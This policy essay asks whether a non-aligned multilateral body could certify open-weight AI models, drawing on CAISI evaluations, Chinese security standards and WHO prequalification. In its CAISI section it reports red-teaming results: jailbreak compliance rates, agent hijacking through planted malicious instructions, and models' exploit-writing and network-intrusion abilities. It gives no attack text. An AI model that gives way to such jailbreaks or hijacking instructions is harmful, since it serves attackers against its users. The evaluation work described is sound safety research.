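# Could a non-aligned multilateral body credibly certify the behavior of open AI models?

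## What certifying an open AI model would mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Hospitals, companies and governments in many countries run such models on their own computers. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and the governments of those two countries do the most testing. In certification, a third party publishes a statement that a specific product met a written standard, so that buyers can have confidence in a product they cannot check themselves. The question is whether a multilateral body that neither the United States nor China controls could issue such statements about how open-weight models behave, and whether readers would have good reason to believe them.

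### The basic terms

A school that buys fire extinguishers can't set them off to check that they work, and it has no laboratory, so it relies on other people's work. A standard states what an extinguisher of a given class must do, such as put out a wood fire of a given size after the extinguisher has spent a night in the cold. A laboratory lights the fire, sets off the extinguisher and records what happens. This is an evaluation, a test or set of tests that gives a result but no verdict. In certification, a certifier compares the result with the standard and publishes a statement that this type of extinguisher, from this factory, met it. The school can't judge the certifier any better than it can judge the extinguisher, so another body provides accreditation, which means it examines laboratories and certifiers and formally recognizes the competent ones.

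The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a common vocabulary for certification, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines a third party as a body that is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A maker's statement about its own product counts only as a "declaration". A certificate offers assurance within a stated scope but is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it.

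Different bodies can write standards, certify products and accredit certifiers. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify products or accredit certifiers, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*. Governments may also run a certifier, but it might not fit the definition of a third party. ISO/IEC classes government purchasing organizations as second parties, along with any outside body that acts for users and under their control. If health ministries both governed the certifier and bought the models, its work could strictly be considered joint testing by buyers rather than third-party certification. This would not be a serious problem, because buyers want to know about faults, but the testers would need some independence from the members' purchasing offices.

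*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes an AI model's weights as the numerical parameters that define its behavior, produced by a very costly training process. An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one, because the developer may withhold the training data and much of the code, leaving users able to run the model but not rebuild it. Open weights still give users more than remote access to a company's server does. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out, someone with the weights can run and adapt the model without continuing to depend on the provider. The developer also cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

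Behavior is what a model outputs or does across a stated range of inputs, tools and languages. It differs from capability, which is what the model can do at its best. For example, a model that can produce the right child's dose of a malaria drug under ideal questioning has the capability. Its behavior includes whether it gives that dose when a nurse asks in Kinyarwanda, and whether it asks for the child's weight before answering if the nurse leaves it out. Behavior also differs from how a developer runs its business. A company could meet ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI work within an organization, and still release a model that gets the dose wrong.

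Much existing AI policy calls for evaluation without defining what counts as passing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provide for self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some allow both. The great majority name a type of test but not the benchmark, the threshold or the condition for failing. An equivalent rule for fire extinguishers would require a test fire without specifying its size or whether the extinguisher must put it out.

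### Why a health ministry would want a certificate

Malaysia already has a case that a certificate would address. Qmed Asia worked with the health ministry's technology assessment section on AskCPG, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from the national clinical guidelines. To handle images, Qmed Asia further trained MedGemma, a small open-weight medical model from Google, to write descriptions of chest X-rays and photographs of eyes and skin. According to Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning*, the assistant serves over a thousand health professionals a month, and running the model on Qmed Asia's own machines kept data private and cut running costs by more than 60%. Google has an obvious interest in a favorable account, and the improvement in reliability that it reports comes from internal evaluations. Nothing suggests that those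 evaluations were poor, but they are closer to a declaration than to a certificate.

Ministries can choose from Chinese as well as American open models. In December 2026 the Chinese company Ant Group released the weights of the main models behind Afu, a health application with 150 million users. Yesil (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources Afu Medical Models*, notes that a health system can run them on private servers, but that publishing the weights does not meet the regulatory requirements for clinical use. A ministry can therefore obtain a capable medical model from either country within hours, but it would have no independent account of how the model behaves.

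Confidentiality and continuity are reasons to download a model even when a hosted one may be better. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, notes that most of the models it compared send data to outside servers, which raises problems for patient privacy and audits, while DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma can run in the user's own secure environment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A model whose weights a ministry had already downloaded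 would have kept working. China could also restrict its companies' future models, so open-weight models are a hedge against restrictions by either government, but only for as long as new ones keep appearing.

In *You cannot download a data centre*, Sadki (2026) divides AI sovereignty into the abilities to choose, leave and judge. Downloadable models help a good deal with choosing and leaving. Judging is harder, and a ministry without testers would most want help with it.

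Cost is one obstacle for a country that wants to certify AI models alone. Dias reports in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that running one well-known academic test suite, which put 30 models through 42 scenarios, took about $38,000 in fees for access to closed models and some 19,500 hours of specialized processor time for the open ones. Initial public allocations for AI trust and safety were roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $82 million in 2025 for the American institute. Certification bodies in many developing countries also lack the staff to take on AI. Dias also reports a worry that a poorer country that depends on foreign aid could not easily withstand tariff threats like those that European AI rules drew. A joint body would spread the cost of testing and might also spread the political exposure.

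The ministry would still need to test a certified model locally. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that existing benchmarks were a poor match for health systems with few resources, so they collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to make a better one. No central body will do that for every district in the world. But such a body could screen out models with serious general faults and publish exactly what it had tested, so the ministry would have fewer models to consider and fewer local checks to run.

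### Who controls a non-aligned body

A certifier is non-aligned if neither the United States nor China controls its mandate, money, appointments or publications. A government that controls the mandate can exclude certain models or faults from testing. One that supplies most of the money can threaten to withdraw it. A government that controls appointments chooses who runs the tests and who signs the results, and one that controls publication can delay or soften a finding.

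Members of a non-aligned body may still have close ties to the United States or China, as many likely members do. The jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied include Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, all military allies of the United States, while 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Excluding every country with close ties to either power would leave very few members. "Non-aligned" here also does not refer to the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of states that dates from the Cold War. Middle powers have a reason to join because, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), none of them can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but together they can keep some agency.

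Non-alignment is a form of independence, which ISO/IEC defines as freedom from another's control. Impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, is a separate property. A body free of both governments could still favor one country's models, for example because all its staff trained in that country's laboratories. Conversely, a body under some political control might report honestly for years, though outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

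### How far a pass should move belief

A certificate is credible to the extent that a pass should change what a careful reader believes. This is a matter of simple probability, and an example with invented figures shows how it works. Call a model "sound" if it really does behave as the standard requires. Suppose that 70% of the models that developers submit are sound, that sound models pass 95% of the time, and that unsound ones slip through 20% of the time. Before the result, a reader should be 70% confident in any given candidate. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

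P(sound | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 0.92.

If the body is biased and passes 60% of unsound models to avoid offending the governments behind them, the same calculation gives 0.665 / 0.845, so about 79% of the models it passes are sound. The table shows the number of passes among 1,000 candidates, 700 of them sound, and adds the limiting case of a body that passes sound and unsound models equally often.

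| Unsound models that pass (invented rates) | Passes by sound models | Passes by unsound models | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 665 | 60 | about 92% |
| 60% | 665 | 180 | about 79% |
| 95% | 665 | 285 | 70%, no change |

The biased body passes every sound model that the honest one does, but it also passes 120 more bad models. A buyer cannot tell these from the sound ones, and so cannot rely on the certificate.

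Suspicion of bias lowers the confidence a reader should have in a certificate, even when the certifying body is honest. A reader who thinks the body is equally likely to be honest or biased should expect 40% of unsound models to pass, and so should be only about 85% confident that a model that passes is sound. That is about halfway between the 92% confidence a reader could have if the body were known to be honest and the 79% if it were known to be biased. An honest body loses this confidence because it cannot show that it is honest, so control over money and appointments matters even before anyone has caught it doing something wrong.

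A certifier can also be biased against some developers. A fail from the honest body should cut confidence that a model is sound from 70% to about 13%. If the body disliked one country's developers and failed half of their sound models, a fail would cut confidence in one of their models only to about 59%, and the developer could reasonably dismiss it. A certifier has this problem with Chinese models if its members lean toward Washington, and with American models if they lean toward Beijing.

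The real rates are unknown, and for some faults they may be very hard to estimate. The sum still helps locate what could go wrong, and it leads to the following conditions for a credible certificate.

- Is the standard meaningful? The 92% is confidence that a model meets the standard, whatever that happens to be. If the standard covers only refusals of dangerous requests in English, a pass is nearly worthless to a ministry worried about drug doses in Kinyarwanda.
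- Is the certified object fixed? A pass is evidence about the weights that the laboratory tested. Anyone can alter an open-weight model afterwards, much as a careless contractor can refill a certified extinguisher with the wrong powder.
- Do the tests detect faults? The 20% in the example depends on the quality of the tests and on how much developers let the testers see.
- Can the body do the work? A body short of staff and computing power will test fewer languages and uses, miss more, and may reach its verdict after users have moved on to a newer model.
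- Is it free to report bad news? The whole distance between 20% and 60% in the example comes from faults that the body would rather not announce.
- Does anyone act on the result? If ministries buy uncertified models anyway, and developers lose nothing by failing, then even a justified 92% has no effect on which models patients and clinicians end up with.

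## How the United States and China judge open models now

The US government publishes tests of Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese government requires companies to test AI services before releasing them to the public in China. A third certifier would be worth paying for only if it gave other countries information they do not get from these programs.

### American assessments of Chinese models

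The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results.

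The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task, an attack called agent hijacking. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

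CAISI (2025) next compared Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, with the same reference models, GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss. Kimi scored 56.2% on a software engineering benchmark, behind GPT-5 (63.0%) and Opus 4 (66.7%) but well ahead of gpt-oss (42.6%), the only American open-weight model in the group. It scored highest on one set of competition mathematics problems, with 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. Its answers to political questions agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

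For DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one measure of ability by a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits these values to all the results and compares the Chinese model's ability with that of earlier American models. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. GPT-5.5, the strongest reference model, scored 1260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. One was PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, on which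 V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, and it cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did better on security. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and chose the most effective for each task and route of attack. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software exploits without a malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often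 than other Chinese ones. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading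 American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the same attack.

### CAISI's mission and its critics

Readers outside the United States have reason to be wary of these results even where the tests are good. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI evaluates both American and "adversary" AI systems, guards American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, and works to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". When the DeepSeek report appeared, Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a congressman cited it to support banning DeepSeek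 from government devices.

Political control has also affected when results come out. In the Just Security essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce's leaders were indecisive. The official wants more testing, done jointly with allies, partly because Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as protectionism. The essay also claims that CAISI has found each new Chinese model more aligned with the Party, in English and other languages as well as Mandarin. The Kimi K2 results do not support this. Kimi showed little such alignment outside Chinese, and CAISI warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because it had expanded the question set.

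Hartford made the fullest attack on the DeepSeek report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the report a political hit piece. He has a stake in the matter because he makes models without refusals. He objects that the report contains no evidence of hidden malicious code and conflates the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with the risk of running the model locally. He also objects that it relies on private benchmarks nobody else can check, leaves out other open models, and doesn't test American models for American bias.

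The complaint about private benchmarks concerns method, and there is a good defense for using them. Public questions can end up in training data, and a developer can choose to report the tests on which its model does well. V4 Pro looked six months more advanced on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than on CAISI's. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and it checked its setup by reproducing a score that DeepSeek had published. Outsiders must still trust CAISI about the private questions. A certifier would also need private questions, but if it had members from many countries, it could let experts from several governments inspect them.

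CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong to say it compared DeepSeek with none. His point applies better to the 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose American reference models were all closed. This matters because a company that hosts a closed model can add filters, known as system-level safeguards, that are not part of the weights. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched these filters off for the American models when it measured capability, so that refusals would not lower their scores. It left them on when it measured safeguards, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters. CAISI disclosed both choices, and each makes sense on its own, since the first measures the most a model can do and the second shows what users of the two products would encounter. Together, though, they compare GLM-5.2 with American models at both their most capable and their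 best protected, a combination that no public user gets. To learn whether Chinese weights behave worse than American weights, a tester would have to run open models from both countries under the same conditions.

The assessments also have smaller problems of method. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report, with a stated error of 0.9 points, and 24.4% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. The gap between models is far larger than this difference, but a certifier with a pass mark of 23% would have failed GLM-5.2 on the first score and passed it on the second. CAISI and UK AISI also acknowledged that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark.

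The framing is also faulty, because "four times as many" Party narratives sounds more alarming than the underlying rates. On one set of questions, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. A ministry working in English might care about the difference, but both rates are low. CAISI also called Kimi K2 only a "modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. But Kimi K2 scored 50.5% on one of the two cyber benchmarks, up from V3.1's 36.7%, and the same as V3.1 on the other.

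Hartford's point about American bias is harder to answer. CAISI asked both countries' models the same questions, so the comparison may well be accurate, but it looked only for the Chinese government's narratives. A body that neither country controlled could test for both governments' narratives, or leave political content out. It could also test what its own members need. CAISI's benchmarks cover hacking, software, science and mathematics, so a health ministry couldn't use them to find out whether a model gives safe advice in Kinyarwanda.

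### China's tests before public release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. The rules apply to services for people in mainland China, so they don't cover posting weights for foreigners to download, although the company will often have built the same model for a Chinese service.

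The governing standard is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, known as TC260-003, that listed 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of individuals' rights, such as privacy
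- answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses, such as medical information.

The 2024 document also set numerical tests. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every risk, draw at least 1,000 at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It needs a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. A third bank of at least 500 questions covers topics the model should answer, including China's political system, history and heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse everything political.

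These rules set pass marks, which Schwab and colleagues found missing from most middle powers' provisions. But a model can pass the test as a whole despite a serious fault in one area. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others, including unreliable medical information. If the bank had 2,000 questions, the 1,000 drawn for a test would include about 10 of the 20 on medical information, and a model could get all 10 wrong and lose only one percentage point.

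The Interim Measures set broad political rules. Generated content must uphold core socialist values and must not incite subversion of state power, promote separatism or damage the country's image. These rules may help explain why Kimi K2 followed the Party's line much more closely in Chinese than in other languages, though CAISI did not test the cause. Companies can run the standard's tests themselves or hire someone to do so, and the authorities then review the application. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also asked the models batches of questions, many about political topics and Xi Jinping. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator, publishes the names of registered services but not their scores or the questions they failed. So a foreign ministry can learn that a service passed, but not how the model behaved or how much the result depended on filters that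 the downloaded weights lack.

### Neutrality rules in American procurement

The US government has its own rules on political content for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, models should be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideology to keep out.

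In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model was trained and tested. A vendor can largely comply by disclosing its choices. The guidance sets no question bank or pass mark, so two agencies could judge the same model differently. The sanction is commercial, since an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

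The American rules are much narrower than the Chinese ones. They bind only vendors selling to the government, and a company can sell a model with any politics to everyone else. But both governments decide which political content counts as a defect, and a model could hardly satisfy both. A frank account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would meet the American demand for historical accuracy but put a Chinese service's registration at risk. A third certifier could not simply adopt either test, and would have to decide which values its own standard may contain.

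### How far open models lag

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from three months to ten or more. Most of this spread has causes other than any US government bias toward longer estimates.

CAISI and Epoch AI, a research group, each combine many benchmarks into one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model reaches a given score to when an open model matches it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes cybersecurity figures from UK AISI, which ran 70 tests of narrow skills.

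| Estimate by | Open models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open models | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
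| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | Days to match an earlier score | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | Days to match an earlier score | 177 days |

The estimated gap depends a lot on the choice of model. Raschka's two figures have the same date and method, yet one is nearly double the other. The gap also depends on what is tested, as CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show. Dates explain some of the remaining variation. UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and an Epoch AI estimate based on earlier models was three months rather than four. *What comes next with open models*, from Interconnects, gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of open models.

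Private tests show longer lags than public ones, whoever runs them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks with public data and code, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro, from a set that included two non-public benchmarks, roughly fits that pattern. CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills most closely matched those of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. Because the two institutes are allies, their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a Chinese or Brazilian laboratory would be. Still, these figures give little sign that CAISI exaggerates the lag. A better check would be for a laboratory that neither government controls to run the same models on the same tests.

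A lag in months can also understate a difference in what models can do. UK AISI cautioned that its cyber figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 did not take full control of any target on ExploitBench, which suggests how much can change at the frontier in a few months.

By Raschka's figures, the most capable model a ministry could download in December 2026 was Chinese, and the best American one was about three months behind it. The most detailed public tests of the Chinese developer's earlier models came from an agency whose mission is to advance that developer's American competitors.

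## WHO prequalification: how a multilateral certifier works

The World Health Organization (WHO) has certified health products since 1987 through a program called prequalification. It judges vaccines, medicines, diagnostic tests and other products against written requirements and publishes lists of those that pass. The program had listed more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025. Many member countries could not do this work themselves, since 70% of countries have regulatory systems too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines effectively, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). WHO is not a regulator, so it can't ban a product or make a manufacturer apply.

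### From application to listing

WHO last revised its procedure for vaccines in 2012. In June 2026 it published a draft replacement for comment that keeps most of the same steps (WHO, 2026).

A manufacturer can apply only if its vaccine is on a priority list, which WHO draws up with the UN agencies that buy vaccines. The vaccine must also suit immunization programs in poorer countries, where refrigeration may be unreliable, and a national regulator that WHO considers competent must already have authorized it. Because WHO assesses only some vaccines, one that isn't prequalified hasn't necessarily failed.

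The manufacturer gives six months' notice and then submits a dossier on one of three dates a year. WHO can limit the number of applications in each round. The dossier covers how the company makes the vaccine, how it controls quality and what the clinical trials found. It must be complete, with no results pending.

If the dossier passes a first screening, WHO sends the manufacturer a bill and the names and CVs of the proposed reviewers. The manufacturer has two weeks to pay and to accept or object to the reviewers. A certifier of AI models might find a similar right to object useful, because a Chinese developer could object to a reviewer with ties to an American competitor, though a developer could also use it to exclude its most critical reviewer.

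WHO prequalification fees are low by the standards of drug regulation. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* lists vaccine application fees of $25,000 to $232,750 as of June 2023, plus $30,000 for a site inspection and an annual fee. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $3.1 million in 2022 for a drug application with clinical data.

WHO's experts review the dossier and send the manufacturer a list of questions. If the vaccine comes from a country whose regulator is on WHO's list of the most capable authorities and agrees to share its reports, the experts can read the regulator's assessment instead of the full dossier. They then concentrate on what the regulator had no reason to study, such as whether the vaccine fits poorer countries' immunization schedules. WHO can also speed up the process in a shortage or an outbreak.

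The draft would change laboratory testing, among other steps. Under the current rules, described in WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, WHO asks for samples and sends them to contracted laboratories. Under the draft, WHO would rely more on tests that the producing country's own laboratory has already done, and independent testing at this stage would be optional.

WHO also inspects the factory. A WHO inspector and outside experts check it against good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for things such as cleanliness, equipment and records. The national regulator may send observers. If the inspection team finds deficiencies, WHO withholds its conclusion until the manufacturer fixes them. The draft allows WHO to review documents instead of visiting, depending on the risk.

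When a vaccine passes, WHO writes to the UN agencies and adds the vaccine to the public list. It usually publishes summaries of the assessment and the inspection some time later, because it must first agree the contents with the manufacturer to protect confidential information. Buyers can therefore act on a listing before they can read the reasons for it.

### After listing

A listing has no expiry date, but the manufacturer must report serious adverse events and quality complaints within 15 days, file an annual report, and tell WHO about changes to the vaccine or its production. Some changes need WHO's approval first. At least once a year, contracted laboratories test samples from three to five batches of each type of vaccine supplied to UN agencies. WHO normally inspects the factory again every three years, or sooner if it has cause.

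If WHO finds a problem or a manufacturer refuses an inspection, WHO can monitor the manufacturer more closely, advise UN agencies to stop buying the vaccine, or remove the vaccine from the list. A company that objects can leave the program, but it would lose its UN customers.

### Where the list gets its force

In the 1980s, UNICEF was buying large quantities of vaccines for poorer countries, and WHO set up prequalification to advise it on which were acceptable. Most international procurement agencies now make prequalification one of their main requirements. An external assessment published by WHO (2019) estimated the donor-funded market open to prequalified products at about $3.5 billion.

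The list matters most where buyers have no other approval to rely on. In malaria and first-line tuberculosis treatment, about 90% of the donor-funded market by value depended on prequalification alone. In HIV medicines, only 21% of the market by value depended on WHO alone, while products with both a WHO listing and approval from a stringent national regulator made up 51%. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of all three diseases, accepts either kind of approval. A certificate for open models would be closer to the malaria case, since no trusted regulator approves such models for general use.

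Buyers also influence what WHO assesses. In February, WHO (2026) joined UNICEF, the Global Drug Facility and other agencies in inviting makers of tuberculosis medicines to apply. UNICEF and the Global Drug Facility both buy medicines, so a manufacturer that answers such an invitation already knows there are customers for its product.

A certifier of open models could not rely on purchasing rules in the same way, because anyone can download a model without buying it. But ministries do pay for computers, adaptation and technical support, and they could require a certificate in those contracts. A certifier would need such commitments early. Even WHO's position is not secure. Rethink Priorities cites a 2019 warning from Médecins Sans Frontières staff that prequalification could matter less as donors hand purchasing over to national governments. Many governments use WHO's list for their own purchases,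 but no donor requires them to.

For vaccines, WHO also relies on the regulator in the producing country. Since 2000, it has required that regulator to be competent, because vaccines are complex and vary from batch to batch, and WHO can't monitor every factory itself. It has also trained regulators to meet the requirement. The number of countries with a functional vaccine regulator rose from 36 in 1997 to 61 in 2017.

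A non-aligned certifier of AI models could not copy this arrangement. Most models would come from the United States and China, so requiring the home government to approve a model first would give each of them a veto over its own companies' applications. The medicines branch of prequalification, which began in 2001, is a better precedent because it has no such requirement. According to WHO's *What We Do*, that branch also lists laboratories competent to test medicines, which is a form of accreditation. An AI certifier could likewise accredit university and government laboratories in its member countries.

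Most regulators in the countries that use a product require their own registration even after WHO has listed it. Registration used to take up to two years. Under a collaborative procedure that began in 2013, WHO gives participating regulators its full assessment and inspection reports. Registration of medicines under this procedure took 93 days on average in 2017, though only about half of the registrations met the 90-day limit that the countries had accepted. An AI certifier could share its private questions and detailed results with member governments in the same way.

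### Effects, cost and delay

The 2019 assessment estimated that each dollar spent on prequalification contributed to savings of $30 to $40. Most of the savings came from competition, as prices fell when manufacturers in developing countries got their products listed. The number of companies with at least one listed medicine rose from 9 in 2003 to 72 in 2018. The savings could have paid for products for about 400 million more patients a year if donors had spent the money on the same causes.

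These figures probably overstate the program's effect somewhat. The assessors acknowledged that other organizations also helped bring prices down. Unitaid, one of the program's main donors, requested the study, and the 41 interviews were with manufacturers, regulators, donors and buyers, but no patients.

More important for a certifier, the assessment judged quality assurance by buyers' policies and interviewees' opinions, and did not measure how often WHO lists a bad product. This is good evidence that buyers trust the list, but not that the list is reliable. The economic case also applies poorly to open models, which are already free to download. A certificate for them would have to justify its cost by preventing harm, or by giving ministries the confidence to use a free model instead of an expensive one.

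Rethink Priorities estimated the program's budget at $30 million to $40 million a year, with about half from Unitaid, a fifth from the Gates Foundation and most of the rest from manufacturers' fees.

WHO aims to assess a full dossier within 270 days, or 100 days when it can rely on another regulator's work. The 2019 assessment found that the whole process usually took a year or less. Outsiders can't easily check this, because WHO set performance indicators in 2017 but had not published the results, according to Hodges, Crissman and colleagues (2022) in *Navigating Complexity to Improve Global Access*. They also found that the program had few permanent staff, partly because member states restrict WHO's hiring, and relied heavily on consultants, some of whom knew little about the procedures for particular products. The pandemic brought in nearly 200 applications for COVID-19 tests. By June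 2022, WHO had assessed 95 and listed 30.

A year is a reasonable wait for a vaccine that a company will sell for decades. But CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V3.1 and its successor, V4 Pro, came about seven months apart. A certifier working at WHO's pace would often certify a model after its developer had replaced it.

### When the list was wrong

The best-documented failure concerns HIV medicines in 2004. Indian companies were making cheap copies of patented drugs. To get a copy listed, they had to show that it was bioequivalent, meaning it delivered the same amount of drug into the blood at about the same rate as the original. They hired contract laboratories to run studies to test this and sent WHO the results.

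WHO had accepted the dossiers for two Cipla medicines, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO removes two AIDS medicines from prequalified products list*. It then inspected the laboratory that had run the studies, found that it did not meet international standards, and removed both medicines from the list in May 2004. In August it removed three Ranbaxy medicines after visits to the company's contract laboratories, as aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list* reports. WHO said at the time, in a statement carried in Sudan Tribune's *Three aids medicines will be removed from prequalification list this week*, that its assessments did not normally include inspecting such laboratories. European rules requiring these inspections had come into force only that May.

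Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list* reports that in November Ranbaxy withdrew all its remaining HIV medicines and Hetero, another company, withdrew six. According to aidsmap, WHO described "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and those it had received, but had no evidence that the medicines themselves were substandard. It still advised patients to switch to other listed products. aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list* reports that Cipla's two medicines later returned to the list, as did seven of Ranbaxy's after other laboratories had repeated the studies.

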